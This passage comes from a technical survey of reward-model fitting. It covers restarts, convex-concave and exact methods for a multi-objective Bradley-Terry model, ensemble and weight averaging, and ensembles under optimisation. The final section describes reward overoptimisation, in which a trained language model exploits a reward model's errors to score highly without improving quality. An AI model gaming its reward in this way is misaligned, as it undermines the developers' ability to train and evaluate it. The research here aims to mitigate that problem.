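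Bradley-Terry depends only on score differences, so two runs of a reward model can give very different scores without disagreeing about any comparison. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, therefore examined score differences as well as scores. They trained ten reward heads on the same dataset of about 50,000 preference pairs. Each head was a single linear layer that turns a language model's internal features into a score. For the same response, the variance of the ten scores was typically between 3 and 14. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads, so the heads did not differ only by a constant.

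Poor local optima cannot explain this disagreement, because Banerjee and colleagues froze the language model while training the ten heads together, which made each head a linear Bradley-Terry model with a convex loss. The heads also saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights, and training probably did not move those far. It lasted half a pass through the data, or 2,060 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the optimiser they used, each weight could move by only about 0.02. A common default for a layer of this size draws starting weights of up to 0.022, so much of the disagreement may be left over from the random start. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in the optimisation. Training the heads to convergence would show how much of it remains.

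The base language model is a larger source of variation than the seed for the final layer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either the Llama or Gemma family of language models. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of family accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words. The difference between the families persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Restarting only the preference training would not reveal this variation, because every run would inherit the same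 base model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds most cleanly. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Their accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

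The reward models' disagreements appeared when they scored new responses. Given 16 candidate responses to a prompt, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chatbot's replies. The response that one model scored highest got lower scores from the others, and the drop was larger for models with a different pretraining seed. The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to raise one reward model's score, which made the language model's text less like the original data.

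Many settings of a large network can fit the recorded preferences about equally well but score unfamiliar text differently, because the data do not determine those scores. The 25 models could therefore show this pattern even if none of them is stuck at a poor optimum. For this reason, a restart experiment on a neural reward model should include responses from the system that the reward model will train or select from.

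## Random restarts and other ways to find a better optimum

Random restarts are the easiest remedy for bad local optima because they work with any model and any optimiser. For linear utilities, other methods choose the starting point more carefully, and one method is guaranteed to find the global minimum when there are two objectives.

### Keeping the best of K runs

*A General System for Heuristic Solution of Convex Problems over Nonconvex Sets* (2016) includes restarts as an outer loop around its optimiser. Applied to a preference model, the loop is:

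1. Draw the starting parameters from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. Run the optimiser until it stops.
3. If the final loss is the lowest so far, store the parameters.
4. After K runs, return the stored parameters.

Suppose each start independently reaches the best basin with probability p. All K starts then miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. If p = ½, five starts all miss it about 3% of the time. If p = 0.1, it takes 29 starts for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. For small p, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p.

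Restarts improve the fit that the researcher keeps, but each run is still as likely to fail as the first. Suppose every failed run ends at a loss g above the best loss. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the kept fit's excess loss, in units of g.

| Runs (K) | Average, p = ½ | Standard deviation, p = ½ | Average, p = 0.1 | Standard deviation, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
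| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 29 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The average always falls with more runs. The spread eventually falls too, but when p is small it widens first. With p = 0.1, a single run usually fails, while the best of five has a nearly even chance of success. So if the results of repeated best-of-five experiments vary more than those of single runs, that doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong.

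The number of starts needed depends on the data. *Blocked Clusterwise Regression* (2020) studies a different non-convex problem, in which the algorithm clusters observations and fits a regression at the same time. For each of several simulated data sources, it runs 200 independent sequences of up to 200 starts and reports how many starts bring the relative error down to 0.1%. Results stopped improving after fewer starts when the clusters were fewer and well separated.

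### What the runs cannot show

In practice, nobody knows p, because measuring it requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which the search is meant to find. The runs show only how often training reaches the best loss found so far. If all the runs end at the same loss, they have found a wide basin, but a narrower one may be deeper.

Completed runs can be used to estimate how often a new start would lead to an optimum not yet found. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1953 that the share of draws whose outcome occurred only once estimates the chance that the next draw has a new outcome. If three of ten runs end at optima that no other run reached, about 30% of starts probably lead to optima not yet found. The estimate does not measure how good those optima are. It is also zero when all ten runs reach the same optimum, which is too low if a rare basin exists.

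If the researcher draws starting points only from outside the best basin, p is zero and no number of restarts helps.

### Choosing by training loss or by held-out loss

Training loss measures how well the search went, but it is less reliable for choosing which model to use, because a chance answer in the data can give a poor optimum a low loss.

The driver from the three-pair example shows how. Suppose she follows MOBT, with the same constants and true weights as before, and the fit restricts every weight to between −4 and 4. In the third pair, her two conflicts cancel, but she still answers "incomparable" 17% of the time. Suppose she does so in the only recorded answer, and calls the first two pairs incomparable as well. The loss then has these two optima, among others:

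| Fitted z | Training loss, three answers | Expected loss per new answer |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | 0.51 | 1.89 |
| (8, −4) | 1.77 | 1.05 |

Choosing by training loss selects the first fit, which has the wrong signs and predicts new answers much worse. The search succeeded in minimizing the loss, but the training data were misleading, so more restarts would only raise the chance of finding the wrong fit.

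Held-out loss would reveal the error, but noise can hide the difference between close fits. The training losses of Bianconi's best and worst runs of Model B differed by about 0.0018 per pair. If two fits differed by that much on average on new pairs, and the difference on a single pair had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 12,000 held-out pairs for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

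The lowest of many held-out losses also tends to underestimate the chosen fit's true loss. If ten fits are equally good and their held-out errors are independent, the lowest loss will be about 1.5 standard errors below the true value on average. Fits tested on the same pairs usually share much of their error, which makes the bias smaller. A third set of answers, used only after the choice, gives an unbiased estimate.

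### Starting from a convex fit

With two objectives, the weights are w₁ = (m + z)/2 and w₂ = (m − z)/2, where m holds the weights of total utility and z describes the conflict. If z = 0, the scores for "indifferent" and "incomparable" are both constant and the loss is convex in m, α and β. This suggests a two-stage fit:

1. Set z = 0 and find the best m, α and β.
2. Add a small random z and train all the parameters together.

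The random z is essential. If both objectives start with identical weights, symmetry gives them identical updates, and gradient descent never separates them.

If the optimiser never raises the loss, the final fit is at least as good as the one it started from. If the starting z is small enough, the final fit therefore cannot be noticeably worse than the best model with a single utility. This guarantee is useful but does not rule out poor optima. In the original three-pair example, the loss is 4.23 at z = 0 and 3.51 at the poor optimum. The convex fit gives a good starting value for total utility, but whether the optimiser gets trapped in that example depends on the signs in the starting z, which are still random. So it makes sense to reuse one convex fit and redraw only z for each restart.

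### The convex-concave procedure

Instead of taking many small steps, the convex-concave procedure solves a series of convex problems. *Confidence bands for a log-concave density* (2020) attributes it to a 2003 paper by Yuille and Rangarajan. It applies to any loss that is the sum of a convex part and a concave part, as the MOBT loss is when γ is fixed. Following the steps in *Least-Squares Linear Dilation-Erosion Regressor Trained using a Convex-Concave Procedure* (2021), a fit would go as follows:

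1. For each incomparable pair, compute the conflict component c at the current parameters, and let v be its direction, with length 1.
2. Replace the concave term −γ‖c‖ with its tangent, −γ(v·c), holding v fixed.
3. Minimise the resulting convex function over all the parameters.
4. Repeat from the new parameters until the loss stops falling.

The loss never rises, because the tangent to a concave function lies on or above the function. The convex function from step 2 therefore equals the true loss at the old parameters and is at least as high everywhere else. Its minimum is no higher than the old loss, and the true loss at the new parameters is no higher than that minimum. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021), which uses the procedure to maximise its objective, notes that the steady improvement also provides a stopping rule.

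With two objectives, v only records which objective favours which option. Each round finds the minimum of the bowl-shaped loss defined by the current guesses for all the incomparable pairs, then updates the guesses at that point. A round that corrects a guess lowers the loss, so no set of guesses can recur. If the weights are bounded, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds.

The procedure may not stop at a good optimum, or even at a local one. *Energy-Aware Federated Learning in Satellite Constellations* (2024) proves convergence to a stationary point for its own problem, meaning a point where the slope gives no direction of improvement, but notes that this point need not be a local minimum. In MOBT, for example, the conflict has no direction at z = 0, so the natural choice is v = 0. The tangent is then flat, the convex problem returns z = 0, and the procedure stops on the ridge.

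*Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016) notes that the result generally depends on the starting point. In the three-pair example, it depends only on the initial signs of z₁ and z₂. If both are positive, the first round goes to the poor optimum at (2.93, 2.93), even from (0.1, 12), from which gradient descent reaches the good side. If the signs differ and the weights stay between −4 and 4, the first round goes to (8, −8) or its mirror image, where the loss is 1.24. The procedure still needs restarts, and half of them fail in this example.

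The procedure does have one theoretical advantage over Adam, which may stop anywhere. The proof of Theorem 3.4 by Drago and colleagues requires only that the fitted parameters minimise the convex function from step 2. So if the parameters are bounded and γ is no lower than its true value, the theorem's error bound applies wherever the procedure stops, including on the ridge.

A search among neighbouring solutions can complement the restarts, as *A General System for Heuristic Solution of Convex Problems over Nonconvex Sets* suggests for its own optimiser. For MOBT, one could reverse the guess for a single incomparable pair, solve the convex problem again, and keep the result if the loss is lower. In the three-pair example, one reversal lowers the loss from 3.51 to 1.24. In a larger dataset, many related pairs may have to change together, so reversing one pair at a time might not lower the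 loss.

### Spectral starting points

A better starting point would take all the incomparable pairs into account at once, instead of drawing signs at random. Spectral methods do this by computing an estimate from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data. Negahban and colleagues describe one for ordinary rankings, called Rank Centrality. It uses a random walk that moves from one option to another more often if the second has usually won their comparisons. The long-run share of time the walk spends at each option estimates e^u, up to a constant factor. Several later ranking algorithms start from this estimate and refine it.

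Bradley-Terry fits have no bad local optima to avoid, but a similar idea can estimate the direction of conflict in MOBT. The obstacle is that answers depend on |z·x|, which hides the sign. Its square, however, can be written as xᵀZx, where Z = zzᵀ is a matrix of rank one, and this expression is linear in the entries of Z. As in Negahban and colleagues' recommendation model, a convex constraint can replace the condition on the rank. The steps would be:

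1. Keep only the pairs that the judge called tied or incomparable. In MOBT, the odds between these two answers depend on the conflict but not on total utility.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "incomparable" from the score xᵀZx + b. Require that xᵀZx is never negative for any x, and limit the sum of Z's diagonal entries, which here equals its nuclear norm.
3. Start z along the eigenvector of Z with the largest eigenvalue, and train the full model from there.

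In the original three-pair example, the scores are Z₁₁ + b and Z₂₂ + b for the two incomparable pairs, and Z₁₁ + Z₂₂ + 2Z₁₂ + b for the tie. The best fit makes the first two high and the third low, so Z₁₂ becomes as negative as the constraints allow. The leading eigenvector is then (1, −1), which is on the good side, so this start always avoids the trap.

That is encouraging, but it is one small example, and the spectral start comes with no guarantee for MOBT. The true score grows with |z·x|, not its square, so the estimated direction is only approximate. The matrix also has k(k + 1)/2 separate entries for k features, or 325 for 25 features, and estimating them takes varied data. The safest choice is to use the spectral start as one of the K starts.

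### An exact method for two objectives

Proposition E.1 of Drago and colleagues turns the picture of overlapping bowls into an algorithm. The true loss is the lower edge of the bowls, so the lowest point of the deepest bowl is the global minimum. With γ fixed and two objectives, the method is:

1. Add the incomparable pairs one at a time. For each sign pattern found so far, and each sign of the new pair, use a linear program to check whether some z satisfies sᵢ(z·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every pair i included so far.
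2. When all the pairs are in, discard one pattern from each mirror-image couple, since swapping the objectives gives the same loss.
3. For every remaining pattern, minimise its convex function L_s.
4. Return the parameters with the lowest result.

Step 3 does not have to keep z inside the region where the pattern applies. If a bowl's lowest point lies outside its region, the true loss at that point is lower than the bowl's value, and another bowl gives that lower loss.

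The result is a global minimum whenever one exists. For data from a MOBT judge, its error bound does not contain the extra term that never shrinks with more data. Knowing the global minimum also lets us measure p on small datasets, by counting how many random starts reach it.

The number of patterns limits this method. For m incomparable pairs and a fixed number of features k, it solves on the order of m^(k − 1) convex problems and m^k linear programs. With 100 pairs and two features, there are at most 100 convex problems. With five features there can be 3,926,176, which would take about 11 hours at a hundredth of a second each. Doubling the number of pairs would multiply that time by about 16. In the grid example of Drago and colleagues, where the feature differences span at most 24 dimensions, a thousand incomparable pairs could require about 3 × 10⁴⁶ convex problems.

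With three objectives, the method has no finite list of patterns to enumerate, because the conflict component can point in any direction in a plane. Allowing only 16 evenly spaced directions would understate the length of any conflict by at most 2%, and enumerating the resulting patterns would give a fit whose loss is close to the global minimum. But with 100 pairs and two features, the bound on the number of patterns rises from 200 to about 170 million.

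### Small linear models and large neural ones

| Method | Guarantee | Cost for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of K restarts | None beyond the best run | K fits |
| Convex start | No worse than one utility, if the loss never rises | One extra convex fit |
| Convex-concave procedure | Loss never rises; the error bound of Theorem 3.4 applies | One convex fit per round, for each start |
| Spectral start | None for MOBT | One convex fit with k(k + 1)/2 matrix entries |
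| Exact method | Global minimum, two objectives only | About m^(k − 1) convex fits |

For a small linear model, restarts take little compute. Drago and colleagues ran their 25-feature grid example on a laptop processor. At that size, a researcher can run hundreds of random starts and add the convex and spectral starts. The exact method is practical only with a handful of features.

For a neural reward model, each restart repeats a whole training run, so K restarts take K times as much compute. Repeating pretraining as well, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, takes far more. The guarantees of the other methods in the table also no longer hold, because those guarantees require utilities that are linear in the parameters.

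Freezing the network and restarting only the final layer, with one set of weights per objective, takes less compute because the network processes each response only once and every restart reuses the stored features. The utilities are linear in the remaining weights, so the convex start and the convex-concave procedure work as before. The exact method still does not work, because a final layer often has thousands of features, and with m incomparable pairs and at least m features, all 2^m sign patterns can occur. Restarts also can't correct poor features while the network is frozen.

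## When averaging fitted models helps and when it destroys information

Keeping the best of K runs discards the other K − 1 fitted models. An ensemble keeps all K and combines their outputs or parameters. If its members make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel, and the combination can fit better than any single run. But if the members have learned the same thing in different coordinates, averaging can cancel what they learned.

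A researcher can average the ensemble members' rewards, their predicted probabilities or their weights. Averaging weights gives the same model as averaging rewards if the reward is linear, but usually not if it is a neural network.

### What convexity guarantees

Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two points to any number. If L is convex and y₁, …, y_K are the members' predictions, then

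L((y₁ + … + y_K)/K) ≤ (L(y₁) + … + L(y_K))/K.

Under Bradley-Terry, averaging the members' rewards also averages their utility differences. Because the loss is convex in the utility difference, the loss of the averaged rewards is at most the average of the members' losses. This holds for each recorded answer, and so for the whole dataset. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) points out that the ensemble is then also no worse than its worst member.

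Averaging predicted probabilities gives the same guarantee for any preference model, because −log p is convex in p regardless of how the model computes p.

Suppose one ensemble member estimates the utility difference between two routes as 3 and another estimates it as −1. The table shows how each average affects the loss.

| Judge's answer | Member with δ = 3 | Member with δ = −1 | Average of the two losses | Averaged rewards | Averaged probabilities |
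|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| B preferred | 3.05 | 0.31 | 1.68 | 1.31 | 0.94 |

Averaging the members' rewards and averaging their probabilities both beat the members' average performance, but neither beats the better member. Averaging rewards works better here if the judge sides with the more confident member; otherwise, averaging probabilities does.

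An average can have a lower loss than every member when the members misrank different pairs. Suppose A wins two comparisons, and one member gives them utility differences of 3 and −1 while the other gives −1 and 3. Each member has a total loss of 1.36. Averaging the utilities gives a difference of 1 for both pairs and a total loss of 0.63.

Random restarts are a poor way to create ensemble members for a linear Bradley-Terry model. If the best fit is unique, every run that converges reaches it, so averaging the runs gives the same model. Useful variation would have to come from another source, such as fitting each member to a different sample of the data.

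### Does another member always help?

With a convex loss, adding a member to an ensemble does not increase its expected loss, provided the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their quality. Mattei and Garreau prove this by noting that the average of K predictions equals the average of the K smaller averages that each leave out one member. By Jensen's inequality, the full ensemble's loss is at most the average loss of those smaller ensembles. If the members are exchangeable, all the smaller ensembles have the same expected loss, so adding the last member cannot raise the expected loss.

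If the loss also curves upwards by at least some fixed amount, as the Bradley-Terry loss does when utility differences are bounded, going from K − 1 members to K brings a guaranteed gain of at least a constant times 1/(K(K − 1)). The constant is larger when the members vary more and are less correlated. The 1/(K(K − 1)) terms add up to 1 − 1/K, so the second member provides half of the total guaranteed gain and the first five together provide 80%.

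The guarantee applies to the loss, and accuracy may not follow the same pattern. Suppose option A is better than option B, and three ensemble members have estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and −3 for A's utility minus B's. Two of them rank the pair correctly, but their average is −0.67, which ranks it wrongly. When Mattei and Garreau trained a network to tell melanomas from benign lesions, the loss fell steadily as they averaged more predictions, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others.

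### Incomparable pairs break the guarantee for rewards

MOBT's loss on "incomparable" has two low regions with higher loss between them, and averaging utilities can give a point in between. With the same constants as before, ensemble members at δ = (4, −4) and δ = (−4, 4) average to δ = (0, 0), which raises the loss on that answer from 0.25 to 1.74. For the other three answers, Jensen's inequality still guarantees that the loss of the averaged utilities is no higher than the members' average loss.

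Averaging later in the calculation avoids the problem. Both members give "incomparable" a probability of 78%, so averaging their probabilities leaves it at 78%. Averaging the four scores that go into the softmax also works, because the loss is convex in those scores, though not in δ. The information is lost only if the averaging happens before the model computes the length of the conflict component, because computing the length removes the sign.

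However, an average of probabilities or scores is no longer a single set of utilities. It can predict the driver's answers, but it doesn't provide the separate rewards for speed and safety that someone would need to reweigh the objectives.

### Two perfect models with a blind average

Let the features of a route be its speed and its safety, and let each row of a weight matrix hold the weights for one objective. Two runs on the same data might return

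[[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The second run has swapped the names of the objectives, so MOBT makes the same predictions from both. Their average is

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]].

Both rows are now the same, so the two utility differences are equal for every pair of routes and the conflict component is always zero. If route A gains 4 units of speed and loses 4 units of safety, averaging lowers the probability of "incomparable" from 78% to 17% and makes "indifferent" the most likely answer, at 48%.

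Averaging preserves total utility, because the columns of all three matrices sum to (1, 1). The average therefore replaces two models of conflict with a model that has a single utility, which a convex fit could have provided directly.

Adding members doesn't solve this. If the objectives are labelled at random in each run, the signs of the conflict tend to cancel, and averaging K members reduces its root-mean-square size to 1/√K of the original. With ten members, the size falls to 32%, and about a quarter of ensembles split five against five and lose the conflict entirely. On the pair above, the expected loss for the answer "incomparable" is 0.25 with one member, 0.99 with two and 1.24 with ten, and it approaches 1.74 as the ensemble grows.

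### With three objectives, conflicts can fade gradually

Theorem 3.5 implies that two equivalent runs with three objectives can differ by any rotation of the conflict component, so the damage from averaging them depends on the angle of rotation. If the angle is θ, the average keeps a fraction cos(θ/2) of the conflict component's length, which is 87% at 60 degrees, 71% at 90 degrees, 50% at 120 degrees and zero at 180 degrees.

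Three members can also cancel completely even when no two of them do. For example, the conflict components (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) are rotations of one another by 120 degrees, and they sum to zero.

Averaging does more limited damage when the members swap only two of the three objectives. If they agree about comfort but swap speed and safety, the average has two identical objectives that each mix speed and safety, and a third that is still comfort. It can still represent a conflict between comfort and the mixture, but not one between speed and safety.

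### Aligning the members first

Equivalent runs differ only in their coordinates, so they should be put in the same coordinates before averaging. Changing coordinates doesn't change any member's predictions. With two objectives, we choose one run as the reference, for example the one with the lowest loss. As before, z is the difference between a run's two weight vectors. If a run's z has a negative inner product with the reference's z, we swap that run's objectives.

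With three or more objectives, alignment has to find the best rotation or reflection:

1. For every run, subtract the average over objectives from each column of the weight matrix. What remains is the matrix C of conflict weights.
2. Find the orthogonal matrix U that minimises the sum of squared differences between C for the reference and UC for the run. A singular value decomposition of the product of the reference's C and the run's transposed C gives the answer directly.
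3. Replace C with UC, add the column averages back, and average the aligned matrices.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to match the internal coordinates of two language models.

Alternatively, one can average quantities that a rotation leaves unchanged. Drago and colleagues prove that, for a fixed γ and varied enough pairs, two fits are equivalent exactly when they share α, β, the weights of total utility and the matrix CᵀC. In the swapped example, both runs have the same CᵀC, so averaging it preserves the conflict without any matching. If the runs differ by more than a rotation, the averaged matrix may need more objectives than the original model had, and the researcher must then drop its smallest eigenvalues. The guarantee now covers only the loss on "incomparable", which is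 convex in these quantities. The losses on the other three answers need not be convex.

With two objectives, alignment restores part of the original guarantee. The loss on an incomparable pair is convex on each side of its ridge, so Jensen's inequality applies to that pair again if all the aligned members agree on which objective favours which option.

### Alignment cannot repair a poor optimum

In the original three-pair example, one run might end at the poor optimum, z = (2.93, 2.93), and another at the good fit, z = (8, −8). These fits differ in which pairs share a direction of conflict, and swapping the objectives in either one doesn't remove that difference.

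| What the researcher does | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the better run | 1.24 |
| Average the two runs' probabilities | 2.16 |
| Pick one of the two runs at random | 2.37 on average |
| Average the two runs' utilities | 2.61 |

Averaging utilities is worse here than picking a run at random, which could not happen with a convex loss. The guarantee for averaging probabilities still holds, but averaging them does much worse than keeping the better run. For linear models fitted to the same data, it makes sense to discard the runs with clearly higher losses before averaging the rest. This averaging often gains little, because aligned runs that have reached the same optimum are the same model.

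### Ten averaged runs on a grid

The grid example of Drago and colleagues shows what alignment can do and where simple relabelling is no longer enough. Each of the ten runs had its own 5,000 comparisons, drawn from 2,000 new paths taken by an exploring agent that ignored the rewards. The researchers fixed γ at the judge's true value, ½, so a wrong scale for the conflict could not distort the result.

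Before averaging, they reordered each run's objectives with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching between learned and true objectives with the smallest total relative distance. Outside a simulation nobody knows the true objectives, so one of the runs would have to serve as the reference.

With two objectives, reordering was enough, and the average recovered both cleanly. The average uses ten times as many comparisons as any one fit, so it has less sampling noise and doesn't show how good a single run is.

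With three objectives, the averaged maps mixed the objectives together. The third objective penalises cells next to an obstacle, and part of that penalty appeared in the maps for the other two. The map for staying in the top row also showed a positive reward at the target cell, which is in the bottom row and should be among the worst cells in that map. Drago and colleagues attribute this to rotation, which reordering cannot undo.

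Averaging may also have contributed to the leakage. Suppose that, after reordering, each run is still rotated by a random angle of up to 60 degrees in either direction. Averaging many runs would then keep about 83% of the conflict, and each objective would pick up about 6% of each of the other two, even though the individual rotations cancel. Drago and colleagues report that the learned rewards had roughly the right range, which fits moderate rotations better than widely scattered ones. Maps from single runs would show how much of the mixing existed before averaging.

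### Averaging the weights of neural reward models

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) notes that an ensemble of k networks with p parameters each has to store and run k × p parameters, while a weight-averaged network has only p. But averaging weights can fail as it did in the swapped-objectives example, on a larger scale, because exchanging two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes its weights but not its output. The earlier toy network with δ = a·b has the same problem. Its equivalent settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) average to (0, 0), where δ is 0, whereas averaging the two networks' rewards would have kept δ at 4.

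Researchers test for this by measuring the loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, meaning that they and the line between them lie in one low-loss region.

Independently trained networks usually fail the test. Li and Shen measured a barrier of 6.28 between two small language models of 160 million parameters. Their other figures put the two models' average loss at about 4.2, so the worst point on the line between them has a loss of about 10.5. That is only slightly better than guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens, which would give 10.8.

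Matching the weights directly lowered the barrier only to 6.04. It fell to 0.18 when the transformations were learned by reducing the loss along the line between the models and both models were allowed to change. These transformations include rotations of the network's internal coordinates, so here too relabelling alone is not enough. For one-billion-parameter models the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23, but it stayed much higher for a pair of seven-billion-parameter OLMo models. Li and Shen tested language and image models, not reward models.

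### What shared pretraining contributes

Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so their weights mostly don't need to be aligned before averaging. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights. They explain that shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough to stay in one region, whereas a shared random starting point does not. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) found a similar pattern in language models. Performance dipped slightly halfway between the weights of an original model and those of versions pretrained further, but these models were far better connected than independently pretrained ones.

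If two sets of weights are close together, the reward is nearly linear between them, so the reward at the average weights nearly equals the average of the two rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, the Jensen guarantee for averaged rewards therefore holds approximately for averaged weights. If the model's gradients did not change at all during training, the reward at the average weights would exactly equal the average reward.

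The members must still differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started some runs from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage. They tested the reward models on 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by language models that had not supplied the training data. Averaging two models' weights was at least as accurate as the two models were on average, and about as accurate as averaging their rewards. The differences were less than one percentage point.

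The difference between averaging weights and averaging rewards was clearer when 25% of the training labels were flipped. Averaging weights reproduced far fewer of the flipped labels and did slightly worse on the correct training labels, but it was more accurate on the new summaries.

Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model. Suppose a run learns to use some feature with probability p. Averaging the rewards of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to p. Averaging their weights makes the feature's strength in each layer proportional to p, and the layers are multiplied together, so its contribution is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 81 times as much as one that 10% learn, instead of nine times as much. If the rare features mostly help a run to memorise wrong labels, reducing their contribution is an advantage.

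So weight averaging destroys information here too, but mostly information that the runs do not share. In the swapped-objectives example, every run contains the conflict, and averaging removes it only because the objectives are ordered differently across runs. Ramé and colleagues' reward models had a single output trained on pairwise preferences, so their results do not show whether shared pretraining would also keep the objectives of a multi-objective reward model in the same order. Giving every run the same starting weights for each objective might help, but this would need testing.

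### What merged reward models have achieved

Ramé and colleagues also trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly under an average of six reward models. In 79.4% of comparisons, a larger language model preferred its summaries to those of a model trained on the best single reward model. Averaging ten reward models did not raise the peak further. The researchers suspect that the last four were less accurate. That fits the theory, under which steady improvement is guaranteed only if the members are exchangeable, and these had been ranked by accuracy. The comparison with averaged rewards used only two members, to limit costs.

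Merging can also happen inside a single network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of one checkpoint into eight "experts", trained them together on preferences, and then merged them into an ordinary reward model by a weighted average. They gave 75% of the weight to one expert, which was active for every input, and fitted the remaining weights to 1,000 preference pairs.

On a test of helpfulness, the best merged model agreed with the human preference 57.6% of the time, against 55.0% for an average of four separate reward models. A single ordinary reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than chance, so the large gain over that baseline is little evidence that merging helps. The comparison with the unmerged experts is more informative but mixed. With six experts active per input, merging improved accuracy on all three tests, but the best harmlessness score in the experiment, 59.8%,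 came from an unmerged model with two active experts.

Averaging outputs is still more flexible, because the members can differ in architecture and pretraining. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a different kind of model to an ensemble of reward models for text and images raised its average score on text-only tests from 80.7 to 82.7. Weighting the members by their validation accuracy or confidence had no clear advantage over a plain average.

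Researchers have also merged models that are not repeated fits of the same preferences. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges text-based reward models with vision-language models, using 400 validation examples to choose the merging settings. *Rewarded soups* (2023) interpolates between language models fine-tuned on different rewards, and notes that this depends on a good shared pretrained starting point.

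Starting from the same model does not always make averaging work. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), merging easily degrades language models trained separately by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, because their weight changes are nearly orthogonal and lie far apart. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained for too long produced worse merges, apparently because merging discards the difficult examples they had memorised. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that a curve sometimes connects two models better than a straight line does, in which case their average may not be the best combination.

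Even when averaging works, it removes only errors that differ between models. If every reward model favours long summaries, as Ramé and colleagues warn, the average will probably favour them too.

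## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

Developers usually fit a reward model to pick the best of many responses, or to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and both uses favour overrated responses. An ensemble reduces this problem only if its members overrate different responses.

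### Why selection is a harder test than prediction

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), its expected score is 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Choosing by true quality instead would give an expected quality of 1.77.

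With errors like these, sampling more responses still raises the expected quality, but more slowly than the score. Overoptimisation, where quality stops improving or falls while the score keeps rising, needs a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses move away from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such errors in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected responses that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning and separated out those containing a word or word fragment with no support in the reward model's training data. They compared each response with one from the original language model. The reward model picked the better response 75.9% of the time for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported ones, and unsupported responses became more common as reinforcement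 learning went on.

Reinforcement learning usually penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained language model and its starting version. If λ is the weight of the penalty and R is the reward, the best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(R/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.1, overrating one response by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to each correctly rated response by e⁵, about 148. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting shortfall in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

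### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the rewards R₁, …, R_n that an ensemble's members give to a response:

- The mean is R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_n)/n.
- The minimum is the lowest of the n rewards.
- The variance penalty is R̄ − c·V, where V is the average squared deviation of the rewards from R̄ and c sets the degree of caution.

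With three members and c = ½, each rule can choose a different response:

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 8 | **4** | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| C | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | **3.17** |

If the third member overrates A, the mean wrongly favours A, while the two more cautious rules avoid it. But those rules also reject A when it is the best response and only the third member scores it correctly. The minimum exceeds the true reward only when every member overrates the response.

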